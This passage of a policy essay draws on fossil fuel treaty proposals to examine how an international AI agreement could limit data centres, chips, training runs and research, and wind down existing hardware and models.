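Even for fossil fuels, "new" needs a definition. A company can raise production by drilling more wells in an old field, or by building a pipeline to a deposit that was too remote to exploit. The campaign group EIA UK (2023) would therefore include exploration, expansion and infrastructure in the ban. The University of Amsterdam's *A Fair Fossil Fuel Phase-Out Is Feasible* proposes "no new avoidable expansion", but governments would probably disagree about which expansion is avoidable.

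Derler and colleagues list several forms the treaty's commitments could take besides a prohibition. Production targets could be absolute, relative or chosen by each country. Negotiators could also set financial targets, adopt technical standards, use taxes or emissions trading, or only require governments to report. For AI, a price or a national target would suit harms that grow with use. A prohibition suits loss of control better, because a developer who could afford the tax on a dangerous training run could still legally carry it out.

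The ban's wording determines whether a government must prevent violations or only try to. In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each party agrees not to exceed certain training limits and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. A government would break this promise if a company evaded its regulators and exceeded the limits. For small numbers of loose chips, the draft asks only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, so a government that made those efforts and failed would still have complied.

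The clause also needs a cutoff date. The estimate of the carbon in developed oil and gas fields included fields under construction, and a ban using the same definition would let companies finish them. The MIRI draft's article on training has no similar exemption for runs already in progress.

Any gap between announcing a ban and starting it would encourage developers to rush to train new models. An oil company needs years to develop a field, but a developer who already has the chips could complete a frontier training run in about a month. Drafters could weaken this incentive by dating the ban from the opening of negotiations, so that a model trained in the meantime would not count as an existing one.

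The four main candidates for the object of the ban compare as follows:

| What the treaty treats as new | What a ban would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre | Growth in large sites for training and running models | Large training runs in existing centres |
| An AI chip | Growth in computing power, wherever the chips go | Training on chips already installed |
| A training run above a FLOP threshold | The largest new models | Smaller runs that use better algorithms, and heavier use of existing models |
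| Research that raises capability | Better algorithms and better chips | Larger runs that use known methods |

### Data centres: the American moratorium bill

A data centre is the nearest AI equivalent of an oil field, and US politicians have already proposed banning new ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. The House version followed on 24 June and went to committee (LegiScan, *US HB9442*, 2026).

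The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), defines an AI data centre as a facility, or several connected ones, used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". A facility also qualifies if it has a peak load above 20 megawatts and either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) adds that the moratorium would cover upgrades to existing centres. Without that provision, owners could raise a site's computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones.

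Twenty megawatts can power roughly 13,000 H100s, which would perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about two days of real training. A regulator who relied only on the power figure would miss sites that could break a strict training limit many times a year. The phrase "at scale" might cover those sites, depending on how officials interpreted it.

A complete freeze on hardware would slow AI progress without stopping it. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms bring the combined growth to about tenfold. If hardware stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, combined growth would fall to about 2.5-fold a year. The slowdown might also be delayed, since companies could first move existing chips from serving customers to training.

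The moratorium would end when Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". This exit condition is political, and Congress could meet it with a weak law.

Supporters also want the moratorium for different reasons. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's text, his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes the 2025 superintelligence statement and the 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

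When House Democrats renewed the call on 17 November 2026, however, they cited energy prices, strain on the grid and pollution (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup*, 2026). These concerns bring in allies who may care little about superintelligence. But a data centre with its own clean power supply would satisfy many of them and could still train a dangerous model.

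Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, which improves the bill's prospects. President Trump's administration has pushed for more data centres, so a veto seems likely.

A moratorium in one country would also push construction abroad. To counter this, the bill would bar exports of key computing hardware to countries without comparable laws on AI safety, labour and the environment, according to the policy tracker PRIA. The Secretary of Energy would also have to publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre. These provisions resemble the trade measures and reporting duties among the options for a fossil fuel treaty, but the American bill would impose them unilaterally.

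### Newly made chips

Chips are the closest AI counterpart to barrels of oil, because factories produce them in countable numbers. Their supply chain is also much narrower than oil's. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain.

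The MIRI draft would let production of new chips continue where inspectors can track the output, and halt it elsewhere. The agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could also limit total annual production. The limit would allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but would prevent a stockpile that a country could use to build superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement.

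Scher and colleagues considered a complete ban on new AI chips. It would carry less risk of smuggling, but people would lose the benefits of running safe models on those chips. They treat the ban as a fallback in case tracking proves infeasible. They are stricter about manufacturing equipment, because chips typically last a few years but a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

One weakness is that the production limit is optional. The Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block any limit. To avoid a much faster race if the deal collapses, the two countries could write an initial limit into the treaty and require consensus to raise it.

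However, a limit on chip production cannot replace a limit on training. The same chips train and run models, so a production limit would restrict hospitals and software companies as well as frontier developers. The developers who already own the most chips would be affected last.

### Training runs: the MIRI thresholds

The MIRI draft's main limit is on training. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and it treats all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, hand over its code and data for review, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

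The draft defines a training run broadly, as any computation that optimises a model's weights, from the main run to later fine-tuning. Chips can perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. This stops a developer from lowering the official total by changing the number format.

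Regulators could permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. They could also stop an approved run if it showed worrying capabilities.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They limit computing power instead because regulators can measure it in advance. They chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained at that limit with 2025 algorithms to be safe, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms.

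The lower limit for post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. A treaty can't realistically stop people from using those released models, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

The 10^22 threshold protects small users. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach it under favourable assumptions and about two years to reach 10^24. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so these estimates relate the training limit to the largest cluster that inspectors can ignore.

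The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest runs of 2026 would use several hundred times the MIRI limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in about seven hours.

The limit would also have blocked much older models. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. The first was GPT-4, from 2023. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The fossil fuel treaty's first pillar would let existing fields keep producing at their present rate, whereas the MIRI draft would limit new training to a scale that developers passed years ago.

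Arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. An AI treaty could set such a limit without taking any models out of service. Companies could keep running models trained with 10^26 FLOP, but the treaty would stop them from training new ones with that much compute.

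The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training may matter more than the 10^24 FLOP limit on training new models. For several years, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP might be weaker than models already in use, so developers seeking progress would start from an existing model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises evidence that reasoning models, which gain much of their ability in post-training, were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. There is too little public data on post-training to know whether 10^23 FLOP is a safe limit.

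### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

Suppose that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a run of C FLOP achieves what would have taken

C × g^t

at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the limit has to fall to

C / g^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), then after three years a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow models that originally required 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

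Scher and colleagues take the threefold figure from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's central estimate that developers needed half as much computing power to match an earlier result after 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. This means the computing power needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate for running models, a factor of about 3 a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

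Other recent estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* cites a factor of about 6 for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the smallest amount of training that had reached each of several capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. Across levels, that amount fell by a median factor of 16 per year and a weighted average of 60. Combining this with other evidence, the author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

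These factors lead to very different treaties:

| Yearly efficiency factor | What a 10^24 limit allows after three years, in starting-year FLOP | Limit needed after three years to hold capability constant | Years until efficiency has improved a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^22 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 |
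| 10 | 10^27 | 10^21 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 |

Once training becomes a hundred times more efficient, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that took 10^26 at the start, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2025. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission and takes a week on 16 H100s, would match one that the treaty originally banned. This would take about four years if efficiency triples each year, but only two at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate.

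The higher estimates may exaggerate how fast a limit would loosen. They measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached, partly through distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under a treaty, developers could still learn from existing strong models but would have no stronger ones to copy. Progress could therefore be fast up to the present frontier and slower beyond it.

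All these estimates also come from a period when training runs were growing, and some improvements help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to a modern Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The researchers projected these trends up to 10^23 FLOP to get the yearly factor of 2.23 in the table. Their largest experiments used only about 10^18 FLOP, so the projection extends five orders of magnitude beyond their data.

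If much of the measured progress depends on growing scale, a limit on scale would slow that progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate once computing power stops growing, however good the algorithms become. It also gives a reason to doubt this outcome, because researchers under a lasting limit might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs.

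AI itself could speed up the search for better algorithms. The evaluation group METR (2026) found many credible claims that this has begun, but could not tell how large the effect is. Drafters therefore can't safely assume that algorithms will improve no faster than they have in the past.

### Lowering the limit

Drafters have known for years that a fixed compute limit would become outdated. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21 FLOP upwards and a conference at least once a year to review the limit. MIRI's draft, two years later, has the same 10^24 limit. If efficiency tripled in each of those years, the limit would have had to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP by then to hold capability at the level Miotti's limit originally allowed.

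Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, let a council of 15 countries confirm the change by majority vote. The later version is probably easier for the two leading powers to accept, but it makes a lasting reduction harder.

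A limit that has to fall every year should not need a new agreement each time. Negotiators could write a schedule into the treaty so that the limit falls automatically unless the parties agree otherwise. This would be the AI counterpart of the non-regression clause proposed for fossil fuels.

The schedule could be too loose or too strict. If it assumed a factor of 3 and the true factor was 10, the permitted capability would grow 37-fold in three years, measured in starting-year FLOP. If it assumed 10 and the true factor was 3, the limit would be 37 times lower than necessary after three years. The first mistake could be irreversible, so it makes sense to choose a factor towards the high end and relax it if tests show that small models remain weak. The MIRI draft already provides for secret testing of new models to inform the limits.

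No schedule can keep lowering the limit indefinitely, though. At a factor of 10, the limit would reach 10^21 FLOP after three years, and a single H100 could do a run of that size in about a month. The authorities would then have to monitor individual researchers' computers. Before that point, the treaty would need a way to slow algorithmic progress.

### Ways round a training limit

A developer can also gain capability without a large training run, for example through heavier inference, which means letting a finished model work on a problem for longer. A limit on training does not restrict this. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that dangerous amounts of inference might still need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. If smaller clusters were enough, the treaty would have to govern how people use existing models, which is much harder than limiting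 training.

Distillation is a second route, because the small model's official computing total excludes its teacher's training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computing power. The MIRI draft could restrict distillation above 10^22 FLOP through its list of approved methods, which covers how developers generate training data.

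A treaty could also count the computing power used to generate the training data. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion weights uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token it generates. Generating a trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so counting that computation would put large-scale distillation from such a model over the limit. This would be less effective against a developer who needed only a small, carefully chosen set of outputs.

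Finally, the MIRI thresholds apply to individual runs, so a developer could divide the work into smaller ones, for example by improving an old model in steps that each stay just below 10^23 FLOP. To prevent this, a clause should add up all the training that a model and its earlier versions receive after the cut-off date.

Developers might also split one large training run across many small clusters in different places. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing their permitted size, but a lower size limit would make monitoring more intrusive. Neither measure helps if researchers find methods that work well on a few ordinary machines.

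### Limits on research

Each of these problems gets worse as methods improve, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. The fossil clause has a partial counterpart in its ban on exploration, which stops companies from gathering information about where they could drill. But exploration yields information about one deposit, whereas anyone who reads about a better training method can use it anywhere.

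The draft would restrict four areas:

- methods that significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computing power it needs
- ways of training powerful systems outside monitored facilities
- better manufacturing techniques for AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would divide restricted work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which they must stop. Governments would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

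Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, efficiency steadily improves, which would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Second, progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of normal progress. Third, a different approach to AI might need far less computing power than current methods, so a FLOP limit would hardly affect it.

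The obvious objection is that the treaty would restrict scientific freedom. Governments would decide which ideas people may study, teach and publish, and could punish them for breaking the rules. It would be hard to define what is banned, because a more efficient training method might help a cancer researcher as much as a frontier developer. Officials could also use this power to suppress work by critics or commercial rivals. Some safety research requires improving or closely studying general systems, so a broad ban could slow the work that would allow the treaty to end.

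Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only one leaves the other free to advance. Without research limits, governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring consumers' machines would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They would rather place narrow restrictions on a small group. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

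They also point to earlier restrictions. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in private work. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to carry out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

These precedents are weaker than they look. In 1979, the US government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy rule violates free speech. The United States also used its arms export rules to restrict cryptography, but only until 1996. Cryptography is probably the closer comparison to AI, since both are mathematics and software with a large civilian market.

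The reply is convincing for a halt of several decades, because no fixed limit on computing power could last that long. For a shorter agreement, the answer depends on the efficiency factor. At a factor of 3, a five-year treaty could lower its limit each year and perhaps manage with light controls on research, but at 10 or 20 it could not. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

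Governments could begin by restricting public funding and publication, as Scher and colleagues suggest, before threatening anyone with prison. Those steps would do little about research that companies already keep secret. Restricting publication would also conflict with the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which depends on open publication. One compromise would give a treaty body confidential access to the research but exclude most independent scientists.

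The rules would have to cover research done by AI systems as well as by people. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate their work. A company could technically comply by dismissing its researchers and assigning the same experiments to a model.

### A possible clause

No published draft appears to combine a limit on training with automatic yearly cuts and a fixed limit on chip production. A clause that did so, using MIRI's numbers, could read:

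1. No party shall conduct or permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that existed when negotiations opened.
2. The total for each model shall include all training of that model and its earlier versions since that date, and the computing power that other models used to generate its training data.
3. Both limits shall fall every year by a factor of [number], unless the parties agree on a different factor after testing new models.
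4. No party shall conduct, fund or permit research, by people or AI systems, that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the computing power needed to train it.
5. World production of AI chips shall not exceed [number] H100-equivalents a year, and the parties may raise this limit only by consensus.

The clause does not ban new data centres, because a limit on chips already restricts what owners could put in them. A national moratorium could still be useful during negotiations, since each new large centre would add to the hardware that the treaty would later have to deal with.

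The third paragraph would probably be the hardest to negotiate. MIRI's draft would let either the United States or China block a lasting cut in the limits. Under this clause, the cuts would continue unless both countries agreed to change them, so each would have to accept in advance that the other could hold it to a limit it later considered too strict.

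## Winding down existing AI hardware and models

Every oil field's output eventually falls, because pumping lowers the pressure underground and brings up more water with the oil. Drilling extra wells slows the decline but costs money. A ban on new fields would therefore end oil production eventually, and the phase-out clause in the fossil fuel treaty would end it sooner and on a schedule. AI chips wear out too, but the models trained on them do not, so an AI agreement can't rely on a similar decline.

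### How fast oil and gas fields decline

For *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025), the International Energy Agency analysed production records from about 15,000 fields. After conventional fields peak, their oil output falls by an average of 5.6% a year and their gas output by 6.8%, even with continued investment. If all investment stopped, world oil production would fall by about 8% a year over the next decade and gas production by 9%. Nearly 90% of the industry's investment in production since 2019 has gone into offsetting declining output from existing fields.

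A fall of 8% a year removes 57% of production in ten years, but the losses would be uneven. Shale wells, which supply most American oil, decline fastest. The IEA estimates that without investment, shale output would fall by more than 35% in the first year. Advanced economies would lose 65% of their production in a decade, compared with 45% in the Middle East and Russia. Halting investment would therefore leave Russia and the Gulf states with a larger share of the market, whereas a schedule would let negotiators decide which producers close first.

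Evans (2025) reports in *IEA reiterates 'no new oil and gas needed'* that the IEA found the world would need no new oil and gas projects if demand fell in line with the 1.5°C limit. But if demand stayed high while fields declined, consumers would face sharply higher prices.

### The dates for rich and poor producers

Newell and colleagues cite research in which the wealthiest producers cut oil and gas output by 74% by 2030 and end it in 2034, while the poorest cut theirs by 14% by 2030 and end it in 2050. Coal production would end in 2030 in developed countries and in 2040 in developing ones.

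The dates come from *Phaseout Pathways for Fossil Fuel Production Within Paris-compliant Carbon Budgets* (Calverley and Anderson, 2022), a study for the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The study ranks 88 countries, which produce almost all the world's oil and gas, by GDP per head after subtracting the oil and gas industry's contribution. Norway and Qatar export a lot of oil and gas but would be rich without it, so they are in the top group with the United States. Saudi Arabia and Russia are in the second group.

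The study starts from a carbon budget that gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. After setting aside a share for coal, Calverley and Anderson gave each of five groups enough of the budget for 9.9 more years of production at the 2018 rate. They then moved about 20% of the two richest groups' combined share to the other three, and gave the poorest group the most:

| Group | Countries | Share of world oil and gas output | Years of output allowed | Cut by 2030 | End of production |
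|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 19 | 35% | 6.6 | 74% | 2034 |
| Second | 14 | 30% | 9.3 | 43% | 2039 |
| Third | 11 | 11% | 11.6 | 28% | 2043 |
| Fourth | 19 | 13% | 13.5 | 18% | 2045 |
| Poorest | 25 | 11% | 15.9 | 14% | 2050 |

Production counts as ended when it falls to 5% of its 2018 level. The 20% transfer was chosen by judgement, because a smaller one gave the poorer groups end dates that looked infeasibly early, and a larger one gave the richer groups end dates with the same problem.

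Natural decline would not be fast enough for the richest group. At the IEA's rate for advanced economies, stopping all investment would cut output by about 57% in eight years, so these countries would also have to shut wells that could still produce. The poorest group's output would fall by about 37% in eight years if its fields were all past their peak and declined at the world average for oil. The scheduled cut is only 14%, so the ban on new fields could restrict these countries more than the phase-out would.

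Treaty drafters would do better to copy the method than the dates, which are already too late for the 1.5°C target. Calverley and Anderson divided up 361 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from January 2022, more than twice the roughly 150 billion that now remain. In their stricter case, with 261 billion tonnes, the richest group had to stop by 2031 and the poorest by 2042. With a 1.7°C limit, the dates would be 2045 and 2062.

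### What an AI wind-down could reduce

An AI agreement has no equivalent of a carbon budget for calculating end dates, so its drafters first have to decide what, if anything, should shrink. They have four main options.

Governments could freeze capability and leave current use alone. Climate campaigners can't accept the equivalent, a ban on new fields only, because burning everything in existing fields would far exceed the carbon budget. But if loss of control begins only above some level of capability, models below that level can keep running without causing it. A freeze fails if developers have already trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. They wrote their draft in 2025, and each stronger model since then has made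 it riskier to rely on a freeze alone.

A second option is to reduce the number of chips. Like a limit on chip production, this would slow any restart of the race but also restrict harmless users.

Drafters could instead require the withdrawal of only the most capable models. This would target the danger more precisely and leave users weaker models to fall back on, but it works only while a few companies hold the weights.

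Finally, an agreement could restrict particular uses, such as automated hacking or replacing workers in certain jobs. This approach suits harms that grow with use. The University of Amsterdam briefing proposes that basic needs and human rights should have first claim on the remaining carbon budget, and an AI agreement could likewise protect medical or educational uses while restricting others. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce because one general model can do all these things, and nobody can monitor a private copy the way a company can monitor its customers' requests.

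A freeze, with a power to withdraw models that turn out to be dangerous, is probably the best starting point for preventing loss of control. Someone more worried about unemployment would start by restricting how AI is used.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their chips. But within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and place it in a site that inspectors could visit.

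Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would keep a register of its chips and update it every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not report chips as broken and keep using them.

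The main reason for consolidating chips is that inspectors cannot yet reliably check from a distance what a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure on-chip monitoring devices would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they see destroying the chips as the only alternative to consolidation. Concentrated chips are also easier to monitor and to disable if a country breaks the agreement.

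They reject two milder plans. Tracking only new chips would leave existing chips unmonitored, and there could still be enough of them to train a dangerous model even if they became a small share of the total. Voluntary registration would fail because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

Finding every AI chip would be hard. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. As an alternative, they consider starting with the largest sites, with ten days to declare those above 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would help inspectors, who could not visit every small cluster at once, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

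A country that keeps its chips has a short breakout time, which is the time it would need to build a banned system after abandoning the agreement. With a million H100-equivalents, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three days. If it had scrapped half its chips, the run would take about six days. Superintelligence might need much more computing power and new research, but halving the chips would still only double the training time.

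Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled both their chips and the chip supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept a shorter breakout time in their own plan because it preserves the benefits of existing AI, which makes it more politically feasible. They also expect strong verification and enforcement to stop a violator in time. Relying on that is reasonable if the violator is a small country, but riskier if it is the United States or China.

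### Why retiring chips is not enough

A natural compromise would be to ban new chips and let the old ones wear out. Suppose that a share r of the chips retires each year, and that training efficiency improves by a factor g. After t years, effective training capacity is

K × ((1 − r) × g)^t

where K is the capacity at the start. If 20% of chips retire each year (an illustrative rate) and efficiency triples, the yearly factor is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. After three years, about half the chips remain, but they can do as much useful training as 14 times the original stock could have done at the start.

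To keep capacity level, either efficiency has to improve more slowly or chips have to retire faster:

| Yearly efficiency factor | Effective capacity after three years if 20% of chips retire annually | Annual retirement needed to keep capacity level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 times the start | 20% |
| 2 | 4 times | 50% |
| 3 | 14 times | 67% |
| 6 | 111 times | 83% |
| 10 | 512 times | 90% |

Without investment, world oil output would fall by 8% a year. The number of chips in this example falls more than twice as fast, but effective computing capacity still grows because efficiency gains outweigh the loss. Ordinary wear and tear would be enough to stop that growth only if the agreement held efficiency gains to a factor of 1.25 a year.

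A single large cut in hardware does not solve the problem either. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, destroying half the chips would delay a given level of capacity by less than eight months, and destroying 90% would delay it by about two years. Slowing research on algorithms would therefore matter more than all but the most drastic cuts in hardware.

But better algorithms also make a chip wind-down less disruptive. If running a model takes less computation each year, fewer chips can serve the same number of users. Retiring chips at a modest pace might therefore have little effect on the public, and it would at least stop hardware growth from adding to the gains in efficiency.

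### Models do not run out

Unlike an oil field, an AI model does not run out with use, because its weights stay the same. Companies retire old models because newer ones are better or cheaper to run. If an agreement stopped stronger models from appearing, that reason would largely disappear, and companies might keep their present models in service for decades.

A trillion model weights also fit on a single hard drive, since they take up about two terabytes in a common 16-bit format. Inspectors can watch a chip being crushed, but they can't prove that a developer has deleted every copy of the weights, so a clause requiring deletion would depend largely on trust. Restricting where the model may run would be more practical.

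An agreement could only partly wind down open-weight models. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, no company or government can recall them. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights in an 8-bit format.

A treaty could still reduce how much people use an open model. Large data centres could stop offering it, and anyone who still wanted it would have to find their own hardware. Many businesses would probably switch to another model, but a criminal group might not. This kind of wind-down would remove many legitimate uses before the dangerous ones.

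It makes sense to deal with open weights before the rest of the wind-down because a release cannot be undone. A ban on releasing the weights of stronger models could begin when negotiations open, since every release before then would add to the models outside the treaty's control. The ban would reduce outside research and give more power to the few companies that hold the weights. If a closed model proved safe, its developer could still release it later.

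### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested how quickly a leading AI model can be withdrawn. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

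The order was a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models. The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models for this reason would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

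The procedure was also unusual. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed the decision. A Commerce Department official told Congress that the law did not require such a review.

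Users had no time to prepare. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described how its writer lost the main tool for a software project and found Anthropic's older models much less accurate. CXM (2026) quoted British MP Alistair Carns complaining that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It then lifted the controls, and general access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release.

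The case shows that withdrawing a closed model is technically easy. The company controlled the servers, so it could cut off its customers within hours and restore access later without retraining the model. The same order could not have recalled an open-weight model. Switching off access also did not destroy the weights, so they could still be stolen, or misused by anyone who already had a copy.

The interruption is less useful as evidence of how disruptive a longer wind-down would be, because the models were new, the interruption was short, and customers could fall back on older models. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for five years would do much more harm. A planned wind-down should therefore give notice, keep a weaker model available, and reserve immediate withdrawal for emergencies. American organisations regained access first, whereas a fair phase-out would protect the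 countries least able to replace what they had lost.

### The Montreal Protocol's schedules

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is the best-known treaty with a working phase-out of this kind. It covers several groups of chemicals, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties first froze CFC production at about the 1986 level. Later revisions required developed countries to cut production to 25% of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

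Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries could delay their cuts in the main controlled chemicals by ten years, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per head. Factories in developed countries could also make extra CFCs to meet developing countries' basic needs. From 2003, the protocol reduced this extra production in steps, to 80%, 50% and then 15% of its 1995–97 average, and ended it in 2010. Developing countries therefore had a legal supply during the transition and less reason to build factories that they would soon have to close.

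The ozone treaty limits new production of chemicals such as CFCs but does not require owners to scrap old equipment. People could keep running refrigerators that contained CFCs, and recycled gas did not count as production. The closest equivalent for AI is to restrict new training and let people keep using existing models. But this approach phases out old refrigerators only because they eventually break, and models do not wear out.

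The Montreal Protocol adds different chemicals together by multiplying the quantity of each by its power to destroy ozone. An AI agreement could similarly convert chips into H100-equivalents. A chemical's power to destroy ozone is a physical property, which scientists can measure more accurately over time, but the training value of an H100 changes whenever someone finds a better algorithm. An AI schedule would therefore need regular revision even if its original figures were accurate.

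The protocol also lets countries transfer production rights to each other, as long as their combined output stays within the limit. This does no harm to the ozone layer, because a tonne of CFCs has the same effect wherever it is made. Similar transfers of AI training rights could be dangerous. If two countries could each train a model with 10^24 FLOP and one gave its allowance to the other, the recipient could train a single model with twice the permitted computation. Rights to run existing models would be safer to trade.

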